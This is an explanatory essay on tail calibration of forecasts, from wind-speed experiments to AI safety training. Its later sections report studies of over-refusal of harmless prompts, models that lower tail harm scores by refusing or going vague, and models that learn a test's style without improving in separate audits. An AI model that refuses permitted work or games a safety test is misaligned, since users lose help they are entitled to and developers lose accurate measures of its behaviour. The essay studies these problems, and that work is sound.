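This selection makes honest forecasters look worse even if nobody is gaming the score. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that evaluates its demand forecast after running out of strawberries by midday. Even a calibrated forecast seems too low if the shop looks only at such days.

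### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The remedy is to score every day, but only on what the forecast implied about extremes. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by starting the integral at a threshold $t$:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{t}^{\infty} \big[F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big]^2 \, dz$$

In the example with equal chances of 4 and 8 m/s, a threshold of 6 m/s gives a score of 0.5 whether the wind blows at 4 or 8. False alarms now count, so exaggerating no longer improves the score. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the extremist in the simulation scores 0.575 and the perfect forecaster 0.018.

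The uninformed forecaster scores 0.019, almost as good as perfect. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores often had no more power to identify the better forecast than ordinary ones, and that very high thresholds could favour the wrong one. If no outcome in the test exceeds the threshold, the score reduces to the integral of $[1 - F(z)]^2$, so the forecast with the least probability above the threshold scores best, whether or not it is right. A safety test with no severe failures would likewise favour whoever forecast the lowest risk.

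More generally, no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof of this and extends it to sets of several scores. The proof mixes a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one, which changes the far tail completely but hardly affects the average score.

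In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) reply that this problem comes from limited data and is not specific to scores for extremes. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a test will probably include no case from the added part, so no statistic could detect it. The same construction can also give a distribution any desired variance. Their reply is convincing for thresholds that the data exceed reasonably often, and testers can check only those thresholds.

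### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately, with two conditions. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues use a version with a fixed threshold $t$ in the wind experiment described below. The occurrence condition is that outcomes exceed the threshold as often as forecast:

$$P(Y > t) = \mathbb{E}[1 - F(t)]$$

The severity condition concerns how far outcomes exceed it. For each exceedance, forecasters calculate a PIT value from the part of the forecast above the threshold:

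$$F_t(y) = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}, \quad y > t$$

These values should also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 12.5 m/s and a 2% chance of more than 15 m/s. If the wind blows at 15 m/s, the value is $(0.98 - 0.90)/0.10 = 0.8$.

A forecaster can meet either condition without the other. If a forecaster doubles the probability of every outcome above the threshold, the shape of the tail doesn't change, so the severity condition still holds, but the forecaster predicts twice as many extremes as they should. Allen and colleagues also describe a forecaster who issues the right mix of calm and stormy forecasts, but on the wrong days. This forecaster's average probability of an extreme is right, but when an extreme occurs, the forecast has usually understated its size.

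The wind experiment combines the conditions in one number. Let $n_t$ be the number of exceedances, $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(n_t)}$ their sorted PIT values, and $O$ the number of exceedances divided by the number forecast. Tail miscalibration is then

$$\text{TMCB} = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \left| O\, z_{(i)} - \frac{i}{n_t} \right|$$

Overall miscalibration uses the same formula, but with the ordinary PIT values of all $n$ cases and without $O$. Both measures are zero, apart from sampling error, for a perfectly calibrated forecast. If the shape of the tail is right, TMCB is about 0.5 when twice as many extremes occur as forecast and about 0.25 when half as many occur, so it penalizes underestimating the frequency of extremes more than overestimating it.

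Errors in occurrence and severity can cancel. If there are twice as many extremes as forecast, but all of them fall in the lower half of the forecast range for extremes, TMCB is close to zero. This combination is uncommon in practice, but it is a good reason to publish the two components alongside TMCB.

### Two simulated forecasters

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simulation in which overall and tail calibration conflict. Each outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\mu$, which varies evenly between −3 and 3. The threshold is 3.23, roughly the 95th percentile of the outcomes.

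One forecaster, $F_1$, mixes the correct curve half and half with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. The upward and downward errors cancel over many forecasts, so $F_1$ is calibrated overall, but it is miscalibrated in the tail. The other forecaster, $F_2$, matches the correct curve above the centre but is twice as wide as it should be below it. The threshold is always above the centre, so $F_2$ is calibrated in the tail but not overall.

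The team then used 100,000 simulated outcomes to find the blend $aF_1 + (1-a)F_2$ with the best log score, another proper scoring rule, which is the negative logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome. The best blend had $a = 0.72$ and scored 1.52, compared with 1.53 for $F_1$ alone and 1.58 for $F_2$ alone. This blend was not calibrated overall or in the tail.

Next they added a penalty to the score for overall miscalibration. As they increased the penalty's weight, $a$ moved towards 1, which gives $F_1$. A penalty for tail miscalibration moved $a$ towards 0, which gives $F_2$. A threshold-weighted version of the log score also moved $a$ towards 0, but more slowly.

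The conflict exists only because no blend equals the true distribution, which would score about 1.42. That distribution is calibrated both overall and in the tail, so there is no trade-off for a model that can represent it and has enough data to learn it. How much a developer has to give up in practice depends on how far the model is from the true distribution, which only an experiment on real data can measure.

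### Training wind forecasts for the tail

The main experiment used 72-hour forecasts for 124 UK weather stations. The UK Met Office runs its weather model several times with slightly different starting conditions, and a statistical model then converts the average and spread of these runs into a probability forecast for each station. Wessel and colleagues trained statistical models of this kind on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. They counted wind speeds above 12.5 m/s as extreme, and these made up about 2.5% of the training observations.

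The study compared three types of model. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) uses a simple linear formula to set the centre and width of a bell curve cut off at zero. A distributional regression network (DRN) sets the same two values with a neural network. A conditional generative model (CGM), also a neural network, assumes no particular curve and generates 250 possible wind speeds.

The team first trained each model on the CRPS alone. They then trained other versions on the CRPS plus five times a penalty, using overall miscalibration, tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS as the penalty. For the networks, they trained 100 copies from different random starts and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage improvement on the test data over the model trained on the CRPS alone, so negative numbers mean worse performance.

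| Model | Penalty in training | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Overall miscalibration | −0.28 | −1.04 | +17.10 | −10.46 |
| EMOS | Tail miscalibration | −4.77 | −1.16 | −187.19 | +65.36 |
| EMOS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09 | +0.12 | −13.55 | +44.81 |
| DRN | Overall miscalibration | −0.12 | −0.11 | +40.97 | −59.08 |
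| DRN | Tail miscalibration | −0.12 | −0.73 | −15.83 | +2.33 |
| DRN | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11 | +0.28 | +10.17 | +48.90 |
| CGM | Overall miscalibration | −0.02 | +0.26 | +15.45 | +32.80 |
| CGM | Tail miscalibration | −0.98 | −2.03 | −42.35 | +56.88 |
| CGM | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15 | +0.43 | +1.15 | +49.28 |

The 187% loss is a large percentage of a small number, because the EMOS model was already well calibrated overall. Wessel and colleagues point out that the 65% gain in the tail is the larger change in absolute terms, which means the tail miscalibration must have started at least about 2.9 times as high as the overall miscalibration. But this comparison doesn't settle whether the trade was worthwhile, because tail miscalibration is an average over the few occasions with extreme winds, while overall miscalibration affects forecasts for every day. The CRPS, which started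 at 1.01 m/s, got worse by about 0.05 m/s.

For EMOS, the threshold-weighted penalty achieved about two thirds of the other penalty's gain in tail calibration and worsened the CRPS by 0.09% instead of 4.77%. This may be partly because the penalty was weaker, since the threshold-weighted CRPS is on a smaller scale and multiplying both penalties by five doesn't make them equally strong. In the two neural models, however, it improved tail calibration by nearly half and also improved overall calibration, so improving one doesn't always worsen the other. The CRPS still got slightly worse in both models.

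Penalising tail miscalibration directly made the threshold-weighted CRPS worse in all three model types. Calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is, so a model can become better calibrated for extremes while getting worse at predicting which days will have them. A proper score measures both calibration and informativeness, so it is the safer training target.

More flexible models did not solve the original problem. All 100 CRPS-trained copies of the CGM, the model that makes the fewest assumptions, were miscalibrated in the tail.

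### What the overall scores missed and what they caught

The 100 CRPS-trained copies of the DRN had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting values and the random order of the data during training. They all had nearly the same CRPS and similarly good overall calibration. But for extreme winds, some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated. A developer who chose among them by CRPS or overall calibration would have picked the tail behaviour more or less at random.

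A large change in tail miscalibration may barely affect overall miscalibration. Suppose two forecasting models differ only in the shape of their forecasts above 12.5 m/s. Their PIT values then differ only when the wind exceeds that speed, or about 2.5% of the time. Each value can change by at most 1, so overall miscalibration can change by at most 0.025. Tail miscalibration is averaged over only those exceedances, so it could go from zero to about 0.5.

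Overall scores can improve while tail calibration gets worse, so a developer who checks only overall scores can miss the decline. Penalising overall miscalibration in the DRN improved overall calibration by 41% and changed the CRPS by about 0.1%, but made tail calibration 59% worse.

Both tail-focused penalties greatly reduced the differences among the 100 copies. They most helped the copies with poor tail calibration and slightly harmed some whose tail calibration was already fine. This may be why the tail penalty improved the DRN by only 2.3% on average. It would make sense to measure a model's tail calibration before deciding whether to train for it.

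The overall scores did reveal another kind of failure. In a separate test, Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in the severity condition, not errors in how often the models predicted extremes. The models met this target by moving a lot of probability above the threshold, so they strongly overpredicted extreme winds. The shape of the tail improved, but the CRPS, overall calibration and combined tail calibration all became much worse.

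Training on the severity penalty recreates the forecaster's dilemma, because the penalty uses only the occasions on which an extreme occurred and does not count false alarms on other days. The CRPS includes those other days, and the models had changed their forecasts for many of them. An overall score can reveal a bad trade-off when the damage spreads to ordinary cases, but is much less likely to when the damage stays within a small share of cases, as it did in the retrained networks.

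Training EMOS with the threshold-weighted penalty made overall calibration 14% worse but changed the CRPS by only 0.09%. Comparing the whole distribution of PIT values with a uniform distribution would reveal the loss of calibration far more readily than the average CRPS would.

### Balancing ordinary and extreme winds

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues had already found a trade-off between the body and tail of the distribution in 48-hour forecasts for the same 124 stations. They trained EMOS models on the threshold-weighted CRPS alone, with each station's 90th percentile as the threshold. This improved the threshold-weighted score by about 1.3% on average and by up to about 2.5% in some groups of stations. The ordinary CRPS got worse, by 3.64% with a truncated bell curve and 2.85% with a similar curve with heavier tails. Groups of stations that improved more in the tail generally got worse overall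 by a larger amount.

Training on a weighted sum of the two scores reduced the trade-off. With the threshold-weighted CRPS multiplied by 20, the model with the truncated bell curve kept nearly all of its gain in the tail, and its CRPS was worse by 1.58% instead of 3.64%. The weighted sum is itself a proper score, so it doesn't reward exaggeration. Changing the weights later requires retraining the model.

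Another remedy is to train one model for ordinary accuracy and one for extremes, then average their forecast distributions:

$$F_{\text{pool}} = \lambda F_{\text{CRPS}} + (1 - \lambda) F_{\text{twCRPS}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, the average kept most of the gain in the tail and avoided most of the loss in CRPS. Users can change $\lambda$ at any time without retraining, but averaging widens the forecasts, which can make them less precise than necessary.

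Both remedies need a lot of data. Wessel and colleagues found little improvement in the threshold-weighted score when they trained on single stations, and higher thresholds required data from more stations. The models did best near the threshold they were trained for. All of them did worse near the 99th percentile, so a model tuned for fairly strong winds may be no better for the most dangerous ones.

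### Harm forecasts and harm classifiers

The same checks would work for forecasts of how harmful a model's answers will be. For each prompt, a forecaster would state a distribution over harm scores before seeing the answer, and a judge would then score the answer. Suppose the threshold for severe harm is a score of 0.75, and the forecasts for 10,000 answers imply that 200 will exceed it. If 400 do, the forecasts understate the frequency of severe harm by half. If 300 of those 400 score above the median that the forecasts gave for answers above the threshold, the forecasts also understate how severe the harm is.

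Coarse grades make the severity condition harder to test. If a judge can give only 0.75 or 1 at the top of the scale, the distribution there has very little shape to check. Allen and colleagues describe a standard adjustment for forecasts with jumps, which randomly spreads the PIT values of tied outcomes across the jump. This makes the test valid but can't recover detail the judge didn't record.

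Sample size is a greater obstacle. If extreme winds were as common in the test period as in training, the 124 stations would have recorded about 1,400 of them over 15 months, although one storm can affect many stations at once. SHARP, the social harm benchmark, has about 45 answers per model in its worst 5%. Checking the tail calibration of forecasts of rare model behaviour, like those of Jones and colleagues, would require a long record of predictions and results.

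The forecaster's dilemma applies to AI risk. If a company reviews its risk forecasts only after incidents, the person who predicts a disaster before every release will look best. A fair comparison also has to include the releases without incidents.

The closest work on calibration in AI safety concerns classifiers, the models that decide whether text is harmful. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, asked language models whether to flag each one, and compared their confidence with how often they were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of decisions, sorted by confidence and weighted by group size. The table shows results for three of the models.

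| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items because it flags nearly everything as harmful. Like the extremist forecaster, it scores best when the test includes only bad outcomes. The problem shows up in its error on harmless items and, in this case, in its overall error too.

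But a low overall error can also be misleading. OLMo-2-7B has the lowest overall ECE of the five models that Hu ranks, yet it misses more than half of the harmful content. A standard correction, which rescales a model's confidence with a single number, reduced the calibration error of the six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any of their decisions, so they missed as much harmful content as before.

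Calibration on a balanced test also doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where harmful content is much rarer. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test where half the items are harmful, and it gives one item an 80% chance of being harmful. If only 1% of items are harmful in ordinary use, and the harmful and harmless items are otherwise like those in the test, the correct probability for the same item is about 4%.

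Dedicated safety classifiers also have calibration problems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them and found six overconfident, including three versions of Llama Guard. In Hu's comparison, dedicated classifiers were better calibrated on average than general-purpose models, but some missed a large share of harm outside the categories they were designed for.

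These results don't measure tail calibration, because the labels only distinguish harmful from harmless. No safety benchmark seems to report both how often severe harm exceeds a forecast threshold and by how much, though a limited search could have missed one. Some of the necessary labels already exist in ToxiGen, one of the seven sources in Safety-Flag, which has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu converted ratings of 4 and 5 to "flag" and 1 and 2 to "do not flag", and left out items rated 3. Testers could use the original ratings, with classifiers that give a probability for each rating instead of a yes or no, to at least check whether the most toxic items are as common as predicted.

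## What language models lose when trained to avoid the worst outputs

A language model can decline to answer, while a weather model has to forecast the wind every day. Declining can be an easier way to improve a tail score than fixing the model's failures. Forecasts for ordinary days got worse in the wind experiments, but a language model may get worse at requests that a safety benchmark doesn't contain.

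Suppose a model's worst answer on StrongREJECT is a detailed recipe for a toxic gas, which scores 1. Training could lower that score in at least four ways.

| Change in the model | Where the cost appears |
|---|---|
| It declines this kind of request but still answers safe questions about gases | Nowhere in its answers |
| It declines anything that mentions toxic gases | Harmless prompts on the same topic |
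| It gives vaguer answers | Ordinary questions that need detail |
| It declines only the wording used in the test | New or reworded harmful prompts |

A benchmark with only harmful prompts can't distinguish these changes. For example, if the recipe's specificity rating fell from 5 to 2 while the answer remained fully convincing, the score would drop from 1 to 0.625. Vagueness is an improvement when it removes dangerous details, but a loss if the model also starts omitting the dose from answers about common medicines.

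### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

Developers usually train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, and a reward model that imitates human preferences scores them. Ordinary RLHF trains the model to maximise the average reward, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) maximise CVaR, the average reward over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. At each step, the model completes a batch of prompts and is trained only on the completions with the lowest rewards. A model trained only on failures learns little about how to succeed, so they first fine-tune it on positive examples. They then begin by training on the full batch and gradually shrink it to the chosen share.

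The experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J, older models that continue a text and don't act as assistants. In one task, the model had to complete a film review so that it sounded positive. After the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with risk-averse training. Risk-averse training also reduced toxicity in two similar tasks.

Chaudhary and colleagues looked for losses in diversity and fluency. The variety of words and phrases hardly changed. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. With three training runs per method, that rise is about five standard errors, while the gain in sentiment is about two. The evidence that perplexity rose is therefore stronger than the evidence that sentiment improved.

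Perplexity also rose with the degree of risk aversion. When the final share fell from 40% to 30% of the batch, the average reward over all test prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.74 and perplexity from 46.3 to 47.5. A further reduction to 20% added only 0.02 to the reward but another 1.1 to perplexity.

One of the published examples suggests a loss that neither the sentiment score nor perplexity would detect. A review opens by calling a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model adds that the acting "was fantastic and I loved" it. The sentiment score is much better than with ordinary RLHF, but the review contradicts itself. Perplexity doesn't measure this because Chaudhary and colleagues calculated it on existing reviews, not on the model's completions.

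Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the possible answers to each prompt. They trained a single model with an adjustable setting for how much of the tail matters. For comparison, they used the method of Chaudhary and colleagues to train separate models, each for a fixed share, which show the trade-off directly. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on film reviews and on prompts from a harmfulness dataset. Higher scores are better.

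| Training target | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of answers | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Worst 90% of answers | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

On the reviews, concentrating on the worst tenth improved the tail a lot and seemed to worsen the broader measure by 0.10. But scores varied by about 0.25 between the five training runs, so that decline could easily be noise.

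The model trained on the worst 10% did better on both harmlessness measures than the model trained on the worst 90%. This is surprising, because training on the worst 90% should be nearly ideal for a test of the worst 80%. That training probably had not found the best model for its target, so both scores could still improve together. A trade-off is unavoidable only when no such improvement is possible.

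The adjustable model roughly matched the better of the two fixed models on every measurement, but with a different setting for each. Developers can therefore use it to adjust the trade-off between tail and average scores without retraining, but they can't get the best of both at the same time.

Liu and colleagues warn that an overly cautious model can become less helpful and less varied, but they measured neither helpfulness nor variety. They scored outputs with classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and harm, and also used a language model to judge only their safety. A model that gave the same polite refusal to every harmful-sounding prompt would probably score very well.

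### Searching for bad answers during training

Reinforcement learning has trouble with rare failures because it learns from answers the model gives. As training reduces the number of bad answers, it has fewer of them to learn from.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to produce the bad answers. This is the idea behind importance sampling, applied to training instead of measurement. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward, the second model aims for the distribution

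$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours low rewards. Suppose a model gives answers with a reward of 5 almost always and an answer with a reward of −5 once in 10,000 times. With $\beta = 1$, the bad answer makes up 69% of $\sigma$. The main model then learns to increase its average reward and to make the answers drawn from $\sigma$ less likely:

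$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}[\log p(y)]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims, and each training step treats $\sigma$ as fixed.

In a toy experiment, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so researchers could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Under ordinary methods, that probability fell quickly and then levelled off. Under the new method, it kept falling to a much lower level, while the average reward was nearly the same.

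Larger tests used SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, with 20,000 prompts that mixed attacks and ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as bad if its reward was below a very low threshold. They compared the share of bad answers with the average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. At low rates of bad answers, the new method gave a better average return than the alternatives did at a similar rate. A trade-off remained, since the settings with the fewest bad answers still gave up some average return.

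The method needs about twice as many samples for each update, so it gets about half as many updates on an equal budget. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the drift penalty, which made training take longer to converge, the method fell far behind ordinary methods on the same budget.

The average return partly checks for over-refusal because the prompts included ordinary requests. A model that refused everything would probably lose a lot of reward, but if it refused only a small group of harmless prompts that look harmful, the average would barely change. Nonsense and irrelevant answers also usually scored low, but not low enough to fall below the threshold for bad answers, so replacing a harmful answer with gibberish would improve the tail result.

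### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab try to protect a model's existing safety while someone trains it for another purpose. For each example in a safety dataset, let $\Delta_i$ be the drop in the log-probability of the safe answer. Their constraint limits the share of examples with a drop of more than $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

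They set $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so the safe answer may become more than about 10% less likely on at most 5% of the examples. A yes-or-no count gives training no direction to follow, so they replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0\big) \le 0.05$$

With these numbers, the expression inside the maximum is $10\Delta_i$. The constraint therefore requires the average drop, counting improvements as zero, to be at most 0.005. The 5% limit follows by Markov's inequality ($0.005/0.1 = 0.05$). Unlike the average constraint that the paper criticises, this one doesn't let gains on some examples cancel losses on others.

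During training, the method changes an update only if it violates the constraint, and then only as much as needed to satisfy it. In the main experiment, half of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Maths accuracy at the start | After unprotected training | After constrained training | Harmful answers, unprotected | Harmful answers, constrained |
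|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

The smaller Qwen model stayed about as safe as it had been at the start (35.0% harmful answers) but missed most of the gains it could have made in maths. The larger one lost nothing compared with unprotected training. On two easier classification tasks, constrained training never lowered scores by more than about five percentage points. A developer who tested only the easy tasks would have concluded that protection barely reduces performance.

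The constraint didn't fully protect the tail either. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the share of harmful answers stayed near its starting value of 54.6%, but the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probabilities rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task. The constraint applies to the likelihood of prepared safe answers in a training set, while the test measures harm in new answers to other prompts, so meeting the constraint doesn't guarantee safer test results. Some of the rise may be noise, as results varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between runs.

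### Refusing harmless prompts

None of these four training studies tested models on harmless prompts that look harmful. The evidence on over-refusal comes from other studies, mostly of safety training in general rather than training on a tail score.

*XSTest* uses handwritten prompts that sound harmful but are safe. Some use words with a second, harmless meaning (killing a computer program), and others put alarming words in safe contexts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such prompts. Language models rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that resembled them, and other models filtered out any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones.

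*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) separates how a request sounds from what an answer would lead to. Each request in its CB-Bench test combines a background sentence that sounds suspicious or innocent with a question that is dangerous or harmless. For instance, someone might describe a fascination with burglary and then ask how locksmiths get a licence. The test has 150 sets, each with all four combinations, on subjects from gene editing to lockpicking. GPT-4o drafted the requests and people selected the best ones.

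Wu and colleagues use the term "consequence-blindness" for models that react to a question's wording and ignore the consequences. Such a model answers dangerous questions when they are worded innocently and refuses harmless ones when they sound suspicious.

Among the 12 models they tested, those that made fewer mistakes of one kind made more of the other, with a rank correlation of about −0.90. Six models answered fewer than 22% of the disguised dangerous questions but refused at least 38% of the suspicious-sounding harmless ones. The other six answered at least 57% of the dangerous questions and refused fewer than 27% of the harmless ones. This agrees with *SSP-Bench*, in which refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together. (The published percentages often don't correspond to a whole number out of 150, so their denominators seem to vary and small differences mean little.)

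A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence that caution itself causes over-refusal, since it changed only the instructions. Without any added instruction, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 35.3% of StrongREJECT requests and 65.6% of XSTest prompts. An instruction about safety lowered these rates to 7.7% and 45.7%. An instruction about consequences lowered them to 6.3% and 50.0%, which is slightly better on both benchmarks but still a large drop in compliance with harmless prompts.

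Refusal rates may also miss milder forms of caution. Wu and colleagues found that suspicious wording made reasoning models (models that write out their thinking before answering) give shorter answers to harmless questions, even when they didn't refuse. One would expect vagueness to appear in these answers, though shorter answers aren't necessarily vaguer.

### Results where both improved

A model can answer fewer dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. Even in the CB-Bench comparison, GPT-OSS-20B answered fewer of the disguised dangerous questions than Llama-3-8B (16.8% against 17.9%) and also refused fewer of the harmless ones (46.2% against 64.6%). Llama-3-8B could evidently have been much less restrictive without becoming less safe.

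Training can also improve both safety and helpfulness. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 answers that included explicit reasoning about consequences. The model's compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench fell from 41.0% to 18.6%, while the share of XSTest prompts it answered rose from 65.6% to 70.6%. Its score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed.

With the same training, Mistral-7B's harmful compliance fell from 75.8% to 15.9%, and the share of XSTest prompts it answered fell slightly, from 70.7% to 67.9%. Training on a comparison dataset with the same pool of prompts but answers without reasoning reduced harmful compliance further, to 6.9%, but the model then answered only 41.9% of the XSTest prompts. How training examples teach caution therefore seems to matter a great deal.

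OpenAI has reported a similar gain on a larger scale. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues rewarded models for giving the most helpful answer that stayed within the safety policy, instead of teaching them to choose between full compliance and refusal. Some answers were therefore less specific by design, for example giving general information without dangerous details. They found that this training made models safer and more helpful, and made the remaining failures less severe.

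Safeguards outside the model can also avoid this loss. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk an AI agent may take during a task. Before each action, the system samples several possible outcomes and estimates the harm, giving the most weight to the worst ones. It compares the estimate with a risk budget shared by all steps of the task, so risk taken early leaves less for later steps. With this system, direct attacks on an agent based on Llama3-70B succeeded 43.5% of the time instead of 87.8%, and the agent's success rate without an attack was 58.3% instead of 55.5%. However, the test without attacks used ordinary tasks, not harmless ones chosen to look suspicious.

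### Learning the test

Wu and colleagues' success with Qwen2.5-7B looks different on their own benchmark, CB-Bench. The table shows the model's mistakes on it before training and after training on each of three datasets.

| Training data | Dangerous questions answered | Harmless questions refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 43.3% |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 41.8% |
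| Answers with reasoning about safety | 19.5% | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Answers with reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 35.0% |

The model in the last row, which improved on XSTest, refused twice as many harmless questions on CB-Bench as before. One plausible reason is that its training data drew on *OR-Bench*, whose prompts are much like those in XSTest, while the separate background sentences in CB-Bench are less familiar. If so, the model learned to recognise one style of harmless prompt, not harmlessness in general. The paper's conclusion that the training reduces over-refusal is true only of the older kind of test.

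A model can learn the style of a test's harmful cases in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. The models' scores on that test improved, but they did no better in separate audits of their behaviour.

Broader training generalised better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though advising on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. It also helped to train on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well.

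The same problem probably affects tail scores more, though the experiments weren't about them. A CVaR95 on StrongREJECT depends on only about 16 answers, so a developer could greatly improve the score by fixing those, without changing how the model responds to anything else.

### Raising the lowest group

A developer can also train for the weakest group of prompts instead of the worst individual answers. If $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $g$ its group, worst-group training chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

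$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta) \mid g\big]$$

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest losses. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) found that this fails in large networks without stronger limits on overfitting. A large network can fit its training examples perfectly in every group. Even the worst group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves nothing to correct, although the network still does badly on new data from that group. With stronger limits on overfitting, accuracy in the worst group improved by 10 to 40 percentage points in two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy remained high.

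Large gains for the weakest group therefore don't have to lower average performance much. But extra weight on one group means less weight on the others, and if the model can't do well on all of them, its performance on some will get worse. The table gives invented failure rates for a model before training and for three possible results of training.

| Result | Privacy | Violence | Self-harm | Average | Worst group | Largest gap |
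|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 4% | 12% | 6.7% | 12% | 8 points |
| Others made worse | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| Exchange | 7% | 7% | 9% | 7.7% | 9% | 2 points |
| Pure improvement | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5.7% | 9% | 5 points |

The second row is an example of levelling down, a term from the philosophy of equality. Derek Parfit used it to name an objection to the view that equality is good in itself, since that view implies that something improves when the better-off lose and nobody gains. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many methods for making algorithms fair level down, because they reduce the gap between groups by making the better-served groups, or sometimes everyone, worse off.

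The objection is decisive against using the gap as a target. It is weaker against worst-group training, which does not reward making other groups worse. In the table, levelling down leaves the worst-group score at 12%. But the score does not penalize such losses either, so the exchange and the pure improvement score the same. Developers can fix this by using the average to choose between models with the same worst-group score. They can also set a minimum standard for every group, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, and then improve overall performance while still meeting that standard.

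In some cases, the weakest group can still improve only if others get worse. With 1,000 prompts per category, the trade-off in the table prevents 30 failures on self-harm and adds 60 on privacy and violence. That is worthwhile if a typical self-harm failure does more than twice as much damage as one of the others, which is quite possible but doesn't follow from the failure rates.

The same reasoning applies to harmful and harmless prompts. On CB-Bench, training Qwen2.5-7B on answers without reasoning lowered its average error from 43.3% to 41.8% but raised its error on the worse of the two question types from 60.6% to 68.8%. Developers using a worst-group score would reject that model, while those using the average would slightly favour it. But a worst-group score also gives refusing a harmless question the same weight as answering a dangerous one. Few developers would accept that for questions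 about explosives, so most would need to weight the two errors before comparing them.

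## Which statistical checks can detect the trade-off

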